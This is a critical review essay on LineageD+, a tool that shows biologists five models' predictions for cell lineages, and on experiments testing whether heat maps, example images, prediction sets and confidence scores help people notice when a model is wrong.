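LineageD+ draws a single tree from the most likely pairs and adds the models' disagreements cell by cell. Hong rejected showing one tree per model because five trees would overwhelm the biologist. The tree is an icicle plot, a diagram of stacked rows in which the block for each parent cell spans the blocks of its two daughters. A 3D view of the embryo appears next to the tree, and selecting a cell in one view highlights it in the other.

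Each cell's block contains a narrow vertical bar with one coloured segment for each proposed sister, with the longest segment at the top. Each segment has the same colour as the proposed sister in the 3D view. Colours are assigned by position, so cells with similar colours are close together.

In Hong's main example, the random forest, the SVM and the neural network all predict that cell 23 is the sister of cell 9, while naive Bayes predicts cells 8 and 19, and KNN predicts none. The bar for cell 9 therefore has three coloured segments, and the one for cell 23 takes up most of the bar. LineageD+ places the bars of two paired cells side by side, so the biologist can also see whether cell 23 has other candidates. A cell with diagonal lines across it has no predicted sister, either because it did not divide in this round or because the models' confidence was too low to pair it.

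When the biologist opens a single cell, the same votes appear as a half-ring, with each segment labelled with the name of a proposed sister. Cells 8 and 19 appear with only one vote each, so the 0.4 cut-off seems to affect the pairing LineageD+ suggests but not the alternatives it displays. A list under the half-ring shows all the other neighbours, which no model proposed.

That list lets the biologist choose the right sister even when every model is wrong. Naive Bayes missed 590 of the 3,740 sister pairs (15.8%), so all five models can't have missed more than 590 of the same pairs. If their errors were independent, all five would have missed only about 20 of the same pairs. The true number is probably well above 20, because the models share their features and training data. Without the list, a biologist would have to find the missing sister in the 3D view.

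Up to this point, the biologist can see how much support a sister has but not which models support it. Double-clicking a cell opens a pop-up with each model's proposals, and hovering over a segment of the half-ring shows which models voted for that pair. Hovering over a model's name highlights every pair it proposed across the tree. These views are optional, which keeps the main screen fairly simple, but a biologist who skips them learns nothing about the individual models.

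The bars and half-rings also include a grey area for uncertainty, which may be the most misleading part of the design. LineageD+ calculates it from the models' accuracies and the biologist's weights. The grey area is small because the five models are wrong on only 6% to 8% of all pairs. But most pairs are non-sisters that the models correctly reject. Among the sisters that a model proposes, 28% to 50% are wrong, and this is the error rate a biologist needs when judging a proposal. Several votes for the same sister make it more credible than a single vote, but how much more can't be calculated from the accuracies. The grey area also doesn't change with the difficulty of the cell, because accuracy is an average over the whole dataset.

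### Directing the biologist to likely mistakes

A biologist studying an embryo with hundreds of cells has hundreds of bars to read, so LineageD+ sorts the pairs to show where to start. Within each large branch of the tree, the least certain pairs are on the left and the most certain on the right. A bar under each parent is almost black for the least certain pairs and greener for more certain ones. Hong expects the biologist to work from left to right and stop once the remaining pairs seem reliable.

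This order saves time if the models are usually right when they agree. Pairs on which all five models make the same mistake end up on the right, where a biologist who stops early won't check them. The order suits someone who plans to check every pair, because the difficult cases come first. The risk of stopping early depends on how many mistakes all five models share, which LineageD+ does not estimate.

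A second feature partly makes up for this, but only after the biologist has found a wrong pair. LineageD+ can then highlight similar pairs in the 3D view, on the assumption that a mistake is likely to recur in places with similar properties. It uses Tanimoto similarity, a standard measure of how much two sets of properties have in common, and highlights every pair above 25%. Unlike the sorting, this method can expose a mistake that all five models share, because it relies on the biologist's correction instead of the models' disagreement. Hong reports no test of whether the highlighted pairs are wrong more often than others.

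Six biologists used the complete display in an observational study, without a comparison group that saw a different one.

### Models as robot faces

A biologist may know little about the five models in LineageD+ beyond their names, and knowing that a vote came from an SVM doesn't help them decide whether to believe it. In *AI-Spectra*, Eerlings, Vanbrabant and colleagues (2024) tried to show each model's background by drawing the model as a robot face. They adapted Chernoff faces, a 1973 technique that turns each number in a set of data into a facial feature, because people quickly notice differences between faces.

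Eerlings and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, using a random combination of settings for each one. Some networks had one hidden layer and others had three. Some were trained mainly on normal images, and others on images that the researchers had rotated, shifted or inverted so that light areas became dark. Each network is shown as a robot with one eye per hidden layer. The robot's mouth tilts if the training images were rotated, and the colours of its eyes reflect how many inverted images the network was trained on. Red cheeks mean that the network has low confidence in its prediction.

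For each new image, the screen shows the ten digits in a row, and the robots stack up above the digit they predict. The tallest stack is the majority's answer. In the paper's example, all the models classify a normal "3" correctly, but their predictions are spread over several digits when the same image is inverted. The model with the most training on inverted images predicts "1", with very red cheeks. Another confidently predicts "8" but was trained on hardly any inverted images. A group of more confident models with more training on inverted images correctly predicts "3".

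The faces give a person a reason to discount a model's vote that they could not get from the model's confidence or the size of the majority. They work here because the models had different training data and because anyone can see that the image is inverted. Faces would help much less with the five LineageD+ models, which all learned from the same embryos and differ only in their type of algorithm. Several of the facial features also mean little to a non-specialist. For example, the colour of a robot's antenna stands for its activation function, a mathematical detail of how the network processes numbers.

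Eerlings and colleagues want to keep the predictions separate instead of averaging them, but the stacks make it easy for a user to count votes and ignore the faces. The paper doesn't report whether users would do this, because its experiments only involved training models on the digits and displaying the results. The inverted "3" is also a single example, in which the display happens to point towards the right answer.

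### Sets of shared predictions

LineageD+ and AI-Spectra show the predictions for one case at a time. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues, 2025) instead groups the predictions for a whole dataset by which models made them. With two models, A and B, the groups are the predictions that only A made, that only B made, and that both made. A user can then open a group to see the cases in it.

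A set diagram of several models' predictions can reveal differences that a score doesn't show. In one example, three models that detect cars have the same average precision of 0.5, but one finds the fronts of cars and the other two find the backs. In the diagram, the first model's predictions form a separate group, and the images in that group are all of car fronts.

The models must make predictions for the same data in the same format, and there must be a rule for deciding when two predictions match. The LineageD+ models would meet these conditions easily, since two predictions match whenever they propose the same pair of cells. For models that draw boxes around objects in a photograph, the rule has to specify when two slightly different boxes mark the same object.

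Five models can produce 31 combinations of one or more models, far too many for a Venn diagram, whose overlapping circles become unreadable beyond about three models. Panavas and colleagues use an UpSet chart, which lists the combinations in a grid and uses bars to show the number of predictions in each.

Panavas and colleagues did test their set-diagram design with users. They built SetMLVis, a tool that applies the design to object-detection models, and compared it with a leading open-source tool that uses more conventional displays. Participants completed more tasks with SetMLVis and reported less mental effort. The tasks came from the literature on evaluating and comparing models, and the tool is meant for people who work with machine learning and have to choose a model. The result is therefore evidence that set diagrams help people understand how models differ over a whole dataset, but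 not that they would help someone make a better decision about a single difficult case.

Grouping predictions could still improve a display like that of LineageD+. A biologist who looks at cell 9 can see that the random forest, the SVM and the neural network chose cell 23 and that the other two models did not, but can't see how often that combination of votes has been right before. A developer could work this out from the labelled embryos by counting how many of the pairs with exactly those three votes were really sisters. If the count used embryos held back from training, it would account for the models' shared mistakes without assuming that their errors are independent. With 3,740 sister pairs spread over 31 combinations, some counts would be too small to be reliable, but the display could show biologists a percentage for the common combinations.

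## What six biologists did with five models

Hong ran the observational study of LineageD+ to find out whether several models could help biologists assign cells better. Hong preregistered the design online and recruited six biologists with 3 to 20 years of research experience.

Three of the six biologists build cell lineages, one of them daily, one weekly and one several times a year. These three had already used LineageD, the earlier tool with a single neural network. The other three study related topics, such as cell division or the analysis of microscope images. None of the six was a machine learning specialist. Three did not use machine learning in their work, two had some experience using it to outline cells in images, and one was familiar with a type of neural network for image processing.

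Each biologist practised on a 16-cell embryo for about 15 minutes, or 20 for the one who took part by video call. They then worked on a 64-cell embryo. Hong had already filled in the top of its tree so that they could concentrate on the models' predictions lower down. This divided the embryo into quarters, which made the task easier because a cell's sister had to be in the same quarter. If all the cells had divided in step, 60 of the 63 merges would have remained, including 32 in the first round. The sessions lasted one to two hours, and everyone finished at least one round.

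### How they used the predictions

Four of the six biologists never consulted the detailed predictions for each cell. They usually had a sister cell in mind when they selected a cell, and they compared that sister with the one LineageD+ proposed. If the proposal was wrong, they corrected it from their own knowledge. A fifth biologist opened the details only when she was unsure. The sixth went through every sister the models proposed, even when the current pair looked right, to make sure the alternatives were wrong.

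Hong doesn't identify the four, but participant numbers and pronouns elsewhere in the thesis show that they included all three lineage builders. The two who opened the details do not build lineages. This fits Hong's conclusion that experienced biologists mainly check the models' answers, while less experienced ones use the details to decide.

With only six people, however, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. If two of them had opened the details for unrelated reasons, the chance that neither was a lineage builder would be one in five. The three builders were also the three who had used LineageD, so they may have been following habits from a tool that had only one model.

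For the four who skipped the details, the five models worked much like a single model that made one proposal per cell. These biologists could still see the coloured bars on the main screen, which show when the models disagree. Hong doesn't report whether anyone used the bars to decide which pairs to examine, so it is unclear whether disagreement helped anyone notice a mistake. The biologists also said they would feel more confident if they checked every pair in a new embryo. That would include the pairs where all five models make the same mistake, but it would save little time.

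Five of the six found some of the assignments difficult and were unsure of their decisions. The sixth knew the embryo well and had no trouble. When a cell had two plausible sisters, the biologists tended to accept the models' choice and planned to return to it later if necessary. This avoids delays, but a wrong pair left in the tree also causes errors in the next round.

A biologist might also forget which pairs were doubtful. When a user of LineageD asked for the next round, the software treated every unchecked pair as confirmed and gave it the same green bar as a pair the user had approved. If LineageD+ kept this rule, the screen would no longer have shown which pairs still needed a second look. Hong doesn't report how often the biologists went back, or whether the choices they accepted were right. Accepting them may have been overreliance or the best available guess.

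The biologist who opened the details only when unsure worried that the proposals might influence her. When a cell had several possible sisters, the software picked one, and she had to try the others by hand. The biologist who went through every proposal was more enthusiastic. She said it felt like discussing the assignment with the computer, and that she did not have to think much.

Hong presents her experience as an example of a person and a model working together, but concedes that it was not really a discussion because the models did not learn from her corrections. Her comment about not having to think much could also come from someone who relies too heavily on the models. Reviewing the proposals protects her against a bad choice among them, but it cannot reveal a sister that no model proposed.

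### Choosing a model

One of the lineage builders said he would need to work with the system for a long time before he could decide how much weight to give each model. He and another builder wanted the software to adjust the weights, although the second builder also liked being able to change them himself. Hong doesn't report which weights the biologists used and didn't test whether they could tell which model was best.

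Hong noticed that the biologists tried to finish as quickly as possible instead of studying the detailed predictions, which could have helped them set the weights. That was reasonable in this study, because working out which model is best takes time and helps with later embryos, but each session had only one embryo after the practice. The biologists' lack of interest is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if they used the tool every week. Four of them also said they had not had enough time to fully try the machine learning, for example on other embryos.

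Several biologists wanted to know the reasons behind the predictions. Two who never opened the details were curious about how the models worked, and two asked why the models had predicted a particular wrong pair. The pop-ups showed which models had voted for the pair, but not why. Three biologists wanted the models to learn from their corrections. This might have reduced repeated mistakes without anyone having to compare models, but Hong expected little benefit because the training data were so limited.

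### The earlier study with one model

*LineageD* (Hong, Trubuil and Isenberg, 2022) had evaluated the single-model tool in much the same way, with five biologists. The embryos in the two studies were the same size, but many things differed besides the number of models, so comparing the studies can't isolate the effect of having five models instead of one.

| | LineageD | LineageD+ |
|---|---|---|
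| Models | One neural network | Five classifiers |
| Participants | Five biologists | Six biologists |
| Earlier experience with LineageD | None | Three of six |
| Setting | All by video call | Five in person, one by video call |
| Practice | Short introduction | 15 to 20 minutes on a 16-cell embryo |
| Main task | 64-cell embryo | 64-cell embryo with the top of the tree filled in |
| Length of session | 60 to 100 minutes | 60 to 120 minutes |
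| Progress | Nobody finished the tree | Everyone finished at least one round |
| Average usability score | 68 | 77.67 |

The usability scores come from the System Usability Scale, a short questionnaire that gives a tool a score from 0 to 100. Hong cites 68 as the average across tools, so LineageD was average and LineageD+ was above average. Hong suggests that better models and a better interface could explain the improvement, but so could the setting, because people in the same room as the researcher could get help quickly. The only biologist who gave LineageD+ a score below 68 was the one who took part remotely. She also doubted that she could have finished the assignments without the researcher's help.

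Hong doesn't discuss earlier experience or the partly completed tree, either of which could have made LineageD+ seem easier to use. The difference could also be due to chance. The six scores had a standard deviation of 15.77, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61 to 94 for the average. That range includes 68, even before allowing for uncertainty in the earlier score, which came from only five people.

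The average of 77.67 is also impossible under the standard scoring. Every person's score is a multiple of 2.5, so six scores could average 77.5 or 77.92 but nothing in between. This may be an arithmetic or typing error. However, Hong and colleagues described the questionnaire in the 2022 study as one based on the scale, so they may have changed the questions or the scoring. If Hong used the same version again, the usual average of 68 might not be the right benchmark for either tool.

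The interviews are also hard to compare. Three of the five biologists in the 2022 study said LineageD could reduce errors and the time needed, although one of them estimated that it took about twice as many clicks as the traditional method. Two biologists, including one of those three, were unsure whether checking and correcting the predictions would be faster than doing the work by hand. Two biologists also called the model essential and said it worked well for small embryos.

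*Plant Cell Lineage Specification based on the Interactive Visualization* (Isenberg, 2023) nevertheless gives the model's unsatisfying results as the reason for moving to several models. Favourable interviews had therefore not been a reliable sign of good predictions, which is a reason for caution about those for LineageD+.

The three biologists who had used both tools said LineageD+ performed much better. However, none of its five models was much more accurate than the network in LineageD, which was right on about 94% of pairs. The five models may still have found more of the sisters, and combining them may have removed some mistakes. But the biologists might also have noticed fewer mistakes because the completed upper tree ruled out many wrong sisters. Two of them liked focusing on one branch of the tree because it narrowed the choices and so reduced potential errors, a benefit that does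 not depend on having five models.

### What "could potentially" is based on

According to the abstract of *Visualizing and Comparing Machine Learning Predictions to Improve Human-AI Teaming*, LineageD+ "could potentially increase biologists' working efficiency" and improve their understanding of embryos. The efficiency claim comes from the interviews, in which Hong asked the biologists how fast they could be, and how confident they would feel, after enough training with the tool. All six expected to save time, even if they checked every pair.

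These were predictions about future use, and Hong did not test them by timing the same work with another tool. The biologist who builds lineages every day expected a large benefit for unfamiliar embryos but less for familiar ones, because she would go through every cell anyway. Two others wanted to try the tool on more embryos before confirming that it was faster.

The same two groups also differed on confidence. The three biologists who don't build lineages thought they would be very confident in their results, while the three who do expected to be about as confident as with their usual method. If this difference is real, LineageD+ may mostly reassure people who have less experience with the task. That helps only if their results are also more accurate, which Hong did not measure.

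The claim about understanding embryos has more to do with the 3D view than with the models. Three biologists said it was important to see the embryo in 3D instead of as flat slices. LineageD already had a 3D view, and all five biologists in the 2022 study said the tool helped them understand how the embryo developed.

The abstract also describes the displays of the models' predictions as easily understandable. All six biologists told Hong so, and they learned to use the main functions within minutes. But Hong didn't test whether they interpreted the displays correctly. A biologist could find the bars easy to read and still misjudge how likely a proposed pair is to be correct, especially because the grey area for uncertainty makes the proposals look more reliable than they are. Four of the six also judged the displays without having used the most detailed ones in the main task.

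The French summary of the thesis goes further than the English abstract, concluding that LineageD+ can significantly improve decision-making. The chapter on LineageD+ doesn't contain the measurements needed to support this. Hong reports that the biologists corrected wrong pairs, but not how many proposals were wrong, how many of the wrong ones they caught, or how many correct pairs they changed by mistake. No group worked with only one model's predictions, and nobody compared the biologists' trees with the pairings the software would have produced by itself. LineageD+ may have improved the biologists' decisions, but the reported results would have looked much the same if it hadn't.

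### What six participants can establish

A study of this size is well suited to finding problems with a tool. If a problem affects 30% of users, there is an 88% chance that at least one of six participants will encounter it (1 − 0.7⁶). Hong's participants found several. Two confused single clicks, which select a cell, with double clicks, which assign one. Another pointed out that the red highlighting could be difficult for people with impaired colour vision. One of the lineage builders noticed a deeper problem. The models treated all the cells in a round as one generation, but a microscope image can show an embryo in the middle of dividing, when some cells belong to a later generation than others.

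Watching the biologists work also showed how they used the tool, which a test of accuracy could have missed. The designers had built several layers of detail for comparing models, but four of the six biologists did their work without them. That is useful to know even if the exact share is uncertain. The result is compatible with anything from 22% to 96% of similar biologists working this way, and the real uncertainty is greater because the six were volunteers recruited through mailing lists and social networks.

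A larger sample would narrow that range, but without a comparison group it would still not show whether the five models helped.

Hong and colleagues gave two reasons for not running an experiment in 2022. They had no reasonable alternative technique to compare with LineageD, and they could not have found enough people skilled in building lineages by hand. The first reason is less convincing for LineageD+, because its designers could have compared it with a version of the same screen that showed only one model's predictions. The shortage of skilled people is a real constraint. The 2022 paper also called for longer studies, because most of the biologists had barely got past learning the tool, but the LineageD+ study was again limited to a single session.

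An experiment with only a few experts is possible, though imprecise. Each biologist could have worked on some embryos with one model and on others with five, with the order varied between people. The first round of a 64-cell embryo has up to 32 sister pairs, so six biologists would make up to 192 decisions per embryo. These decisions would not be independent, because the same six people would be judging the same pairs, so only a large difference would stand out. The researchers would also need a trusted tree to compare the answers with, and experts sometimes disagree about the right tree. They could leave out the disputed pairs, but those may be the ones on which the biologists most need help.

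Other researchers have counted errors in studies with very few experts. In *Recognition and reconstruction of cell differentiation patterns with deep learning*, five experts used a cell's seven nearest neighbours to predict which type it would become, with 100 predictions for each setting of the data. The experts had written the paper themselves, so they were hardly neutral, but their answers could be scored and compared with the model's.

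*Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* describes a test on only ten brain-tumour cases that compared a human expert, a model, and a person who could see the model's predictions and explanations. The expert alone was 53% accurate and the model alone 73%. The estimates were very uncertain, and for one type of case the model's accuracy was 67% with an interval from 40% to 90%. An experiment with LineageD+ might have produced an equally uncertain estimate of the effect, but later studies could have improved it.

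No such follow-up seems to exist yet. Hughes and Habli cite the LineageD+ article in their survey of human-AI teams, and Arizona State University's record for *Visualizing and Comparing Machine Learning Predictions to Improve Human-AI Teaming* listed one Scopus citation. The software and study materials are public, so another group could run the comparison with one model.

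## Whether visual tools help people notice that a model is wrong

Unlike Hong, researchers who study displays of a single model often count the wrong predictions people catch, in experiments with hundreds of people and a comparison group. Most participants were non-specialists judging photographs, apartment prices or unfamiliar symbols, so the results may not carry over to biologists.

### Accepting more predictions and catching more errors

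Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. People see each prediction and accept or reject it, and rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer. The table compares a plain display with two hypothetical improvements.

| | Plain display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| Wrong predictions rejected (of 20) | 10 | 5 | 15 |
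| Final answers that are right (of 100) | 70 | 77 | 75 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 1.35 |

Display B helps people notice mistakes, but a researcher who measured only accuracy would choose display A. Accuracy is seven points higher with display A than with the plain display, but users catch half as many errors. They are more accurate because they accept nearly every prediction from a model that is usually right. They would have been more accurate still, with 80 right, if they had accepted every prediction.

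The ranking also depends on the share of test cases that the model gets wrong. If half of the model's predictions were wrong and people behaved as before, they would be right 62.5% of the time with the plain display, 57.5% with A and 75% with B. Researchers often include extra wrong predictions so that they have enough errors to study. This makes accuracy on the test a better measure of error detection but a poor predictor of accuracy in ordinary use.

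*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) likewise argues that accuracy and agreement with the AI can hide a change in how much evidence people require before they decide. Some of the datasets Berger and colleagues analysed included AI advice with explanations. Compared with plain advice, explanations had no clear overall effect on discrimination or the general tendency to accept advice.

### Heat maps

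A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the model's prediction. One common method, integrated gradients, fades the image in from a blank one and adds up how much each pixel changes the prediction along the way. If a model predicts a person's age from a photograph, a map that highlights the eyes and wrinkles is reassuring, but one that highlights the wall behind the person should make the user suspicious.

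In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested whether visual explanations help people notice that a model is wrong. They asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs and randomly assigned about 83 of them to each display. Some people saw a model's prediction with a genuine heat map from that model. Others saw the same prediction with a heat map from a second model, which the researchers had trained to rely on the brightness of the background. A third group saw a random map that highlighted a patch near the edge of the picture.

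| Display | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| No model | 10.0 |
| Prediction only | 8.4 |
| Prediction with genuine heat map | 8.0 |
| Prediction with background heat map | 8.5 |
| Prediction with random heat map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from a character called Pat | 8.0 |
| Range of ages instead of one age | 8.0 |
| Model alone | 8.5 |

The model's predictions helped, but none of the heat maps significantly changed people's accuracy or how closely they followed the model. Giving the model a name and a cartoon face worked as well as the genuine map. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. People rated the random maps as fairly reasonable, at 4.71 out of 7, compared with 5.37 for the genuine ones. One participant noticed that the model seemed bad at finding the face but accepted its predictions because the ages sounded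 about right.

That participant's decision was sensible. All the predictions came from the same good model, so a strange map was no sign that a prediction was wrong. The experiment shows that an absurd heat map doesn't stop people from accepting a prediction, but it can't establish whether real heat maps look different when a model makes a mistake.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, examined that question without human readers. They trained two image classifiers on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms. For each flag, Chapagai and colleagues calculated how strongly the saliency map's heat was concentrated on the chest. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen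 correct flag would score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%.

For the first classifier, the heat map scored 48% at the original hospital, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi. The model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the cut-off for a flag, reached 65%, 61% and 69%. Adding the heat-map score to an error detector based on confidence improved it by at most about one point, and made it worse in Hanoi. After accounting for confidence, more concentrated heat was associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer in Hanoi.

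A radiologist could use more of the map than this one number, for example by checking whether the heat lies on the right part of the lung. But a radiologist who treated misplaced heat as a sign of error would reject many correct predictions. In 31% of the cases where the first classifier correctly flagged a finding at Stanford, the map's hottest point fell outside the area that radiologists had outlined.

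### Looking for a false cue

Heat maps might still help someone decide whether a whole model is fit for use. A model can learn a shortcut, such as recognising a hospital's tag on an X-ray instead of the disease, and may then fail wherever the tag is missing. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to have such faults and tested whether explanations revealed them.

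In their user study, 200 people judged whether a dog breed classifier was ready for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. One group saw heat maps. Another saw scores for how much the prediction depended on named concepts, which could include the false cue. A third saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only predictions. The researchers warned some participants about possible false cues and left the others to find them. The table gives the median recommendation on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

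| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned and saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model. The influential images seem to have made unwarned people more cautious about both models without changing how well they told the two apart. The heat maps and concept scores look slightly better than Adebayo and colleagues' summary suggests, because unwarned people who saw them rated the faulty model one point below the sound one. But their median rating of the faulty model was still 3, the middle of the scale, which would not stop anyone from using it.

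Concept scores can test for a false cue only if someone has thought of it first. Heat maps don't require this, but in Adebayo and colleagues' computer tests the maps often highlighted a tag even when the model didn't rely on it. All the methods did poorly with a blurred background, which has no distinct object for a map to highlight.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective. This is a reason not to dismiss every method, but people may not notice a difference between explanations that software can measure.

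### Similar examples and matched regions

A tool can show training images that resemble the new image instead of highlighting pixels. If a model identifies a bird as a flycatcher, for example, the tool might show five flycatchers from the training data. The user should become suspicious if the new bird doesn't look like them.

The usual way of choosing example images makes it harder to notice that a model is wrong. The software picks the most similar images from the predicted category, so even a wrong prediction comes with convincing lookalikes. One remedy is to show which parts of the original image and the example the software matched, by dividing each image into 49 squares and drawing boxes around the five pairs of squares that contributed most to the comparison. A mistake might then show up as a match between two patches of background, or between body parts with different markings.

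Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested these displays on 709 people. Each person judged 30 predictions as right or wrong, and the researchers drew equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions. Everyone saw the model's confidence, including the group without an explanation. The table shows the results for bird species, using the better of two matching methods. The last two columns and the 96.3% are calculated from the published rates.

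| Display | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Judgments right in the study | Judgments right if 85% of predictions are correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 82.6% | 1.05 |
| Similar examples | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 86.8% | 1.35 |
| Examples with matched regions | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 81.1% | 1.17 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that matched regions help people reject the AI's mistakes, while plain examples tend to mislead them. People with matched regions rejected 53.5% of wrong predictions, compared with 33.2% for people with plain examples. But people with matched regions also rejected more of the correct predictions, so part of the gain came from being more suspicious of every prediction.

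The bird classifiers were actually right about 85% of the time. At that accuracy, matched regions would help people catch three more errors per 100 predictions than plain examples would, but people would also reject about nine more correct predictions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed error is than an unnecessary check. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if errors were rarer, which they might not.

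Measured by d′, people were best at telling correct predictions from wrong ones when they saw plain examples, although they were far too willing to accept predictions. This ranking is uncertain because d′ assumes that people's impressions follow a bell curve, which matters most when a rate is close to 100%. The groups also saw different images, chosen to suit the classifier each group was using, so the mistakes may have been easier to spot in some groups.

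A narrower comparison gives stronger evidence for the boxes. Nguyen and colleagues showed examples from the same classifier with and without them, and accuracy on the birds was 69.7% with the boxes and 65.7% without. For a second matching method, it was 67.6% with the boxes and 64.1% without. But on photographs of everyday objects, the boxes made no significant difference, and the group that saw only a confidence score did best, with 81.6% of judgments right, compared with 75.8% to 78.9% for people who also saw examples. People can usually recognise such objects without help, so the examples may have given them little except reasons to agree with the model.

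Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tackled the lookalike problem by choosing different examples. Their method builds a typical image, or prototype, of each category by taking the median value of every pixel. It also identifies the regions that matter most for recognising the category. It then scores each training image by its distance from the prototype within those regions:

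L = ρ Σ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

N is the training image, P is the prototype, each Mᵢ is a mask that keeps one important region, and ρ is a constant weight. The user sees the three images with the lowest scores. The formula doesn't include the new image, so these three are in effect typical members of the predicted category. If the prediction is wrong, the new image should look out of place among them.

Ford and Keane tested the method on 98 people who judged a model's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. Half of the 36 readings were wrong. On a five-point scale of correctness, people who saw typical examples rated the wrong readings 2.49 on average, while people who saw ordinary lookalikes rated them 2.83. Ratings of the correct readings were almost identical, at 4.33 and 4.35. People who saw typical examples were also faster, taking 12.9 seconds per digit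 compared with 15.7.

This is better evidence than the bird study provides that people got better at telling wrong predictions from correct ones, because they became more critical only of the wrong ones. But the effect is modest and comes from one set of clean, centred images. Every participant saw examples of some kind, so the experiment doesn't show that typical examples are better than none. People also didn't rate typical examples as more helpful than lookalikes, which is another reason to be cautious about judging a display from interviews.

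### Sets of possible labels

A model can also list several possible answers instead of giving only its favourite. For a blurry photograph, the list might be "otter, seal, beaver". A method called conformal prediction decides how long the list should be. It uses extra examples with known answers to find a cut-off, τ_cal, that the correct label's score reaches in, say, 90% of cases. For a new image x, the set contains every label y whose score τ is at least that high:

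Γ(x) = { y : τ(x, y) ≥ τ_cal }

If the new images resemble the extra examples, about 90% of the sets will contain the right answer. Users can tell from a long set that the prediction is uncertain, but a short set that leaves out the right answer looks the same as one that includes it. The 90% is also an average, so the method may do worse on difficult images.

*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) compared prediction sets with single labels. The study divided 30 people into two groups and showed both the same 18 images. Accuracy was 76% in each group, but average trust in the model was 8.00 out of 10 with sets and 5.87 with single labels. People also found the sets more useful, especially for difficult images.

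The choice of images favoured the sets. For six of the 18 images, the single prediction was wrong but the set included the right answer, and the researchers did not deliberately include any sets that missed it. Even so, accuracy on the hardest third was 66% with sets and 64% with single labels, a difference far too small to be meaningful with groups of 15. The study could have missed a moderate benefit, but it shows that trust can rise without a measurable gain in accuracy.

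Very long sets are a practical problem. With one version of the method, a fifth of the images had sets of more than 15 labels. Babbar and colleagues therefore trained the model to leave some images to the person and show sets only for the rest. In another experiment, people were more accurate with this arrangement than with sets for every image. Both the shorter sets and the choice of which images to leave to people may have contributed to the improvement.

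### Confidence scores

The simplest warning that a model may be wrong is a low confidence score. The comparisons above suggest that confidence scores are hard to improve on. Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding explanations to the score, and in Nguyen and colleagues' study of everyday objects, people did best when they saw only the score.

The age experiment included a similar display, which showed a range covering the model's three most likely ages, with an explanation that a wider range meant more uncertainty. Chu and colleagues looked separately at cases where the person was likely to be accurate and the model was not. In those cases, most of the best displays made people's guesses significantly worse than guessing without the model, but the range did not. The range may have helped people ignore bad predictions, although the differences between the best displays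 were not significant.

In the X-ray study, confidence scores were a weak guide to which of the first classifier's flags were false. In Hanoi, 57% of all its flags were false, as were 42% of the half with the highest confidence. A radiologist who checked only the low-confidence flags would have missed many errors. Confidence was more informative about findings that the classifier had failed to flag. The scores separated these from correct negatives 70% to 84% of the time, because many missed findings had scored just below the cut-off. A display that shows scores only for positive predictions leaves out this information.

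### Showing how the model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model simple enough to show in full. Some participants saw the model's formula, which, for example, added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. Both groups received the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the display.

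The critical test was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added the full amount for each bathroom. People who saw the formula had the information to work this out, but in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they stayed closer to the inflated price than those who didn't see it. The same thing happened in the second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States.

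In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer did harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment, and that making their own estimate first had made them look at it. To test this, they showed some of 800 more people a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the message moved further from the inflated price, and seeing the formula made no significant difference among them. Without the message, seeing the formula was harmful again.

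The alert is promising because it draws attention to the case instead of the model. But it appeared only on the two apartments that the model had badly overpriced. A real alert would also mark unusual apartments that the model had priced correctly, and people might then move away from good predictions. We can't tell from the experiment whether the alert helped people distinguish wrong predictions from right ones or only made them distrust the marked predictions.

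### Whether poor explanations are to blame

Defenders of visual tools can argue that researchers have tested bad explanations on unsuitable tasks. The X-ray results support this for heat maps, since users can't tell right predictions from wrong ones, however closely they look, if the maps are much the same for both. Age guessing may be a poor task for heat maps, because knowing that a model used the wrinkles around someone's eyes doesn't reveal whether the person is 45 or 55. The Kannada experiment also supports the argument, because changing which examples people saw was enough to improve their judgments.

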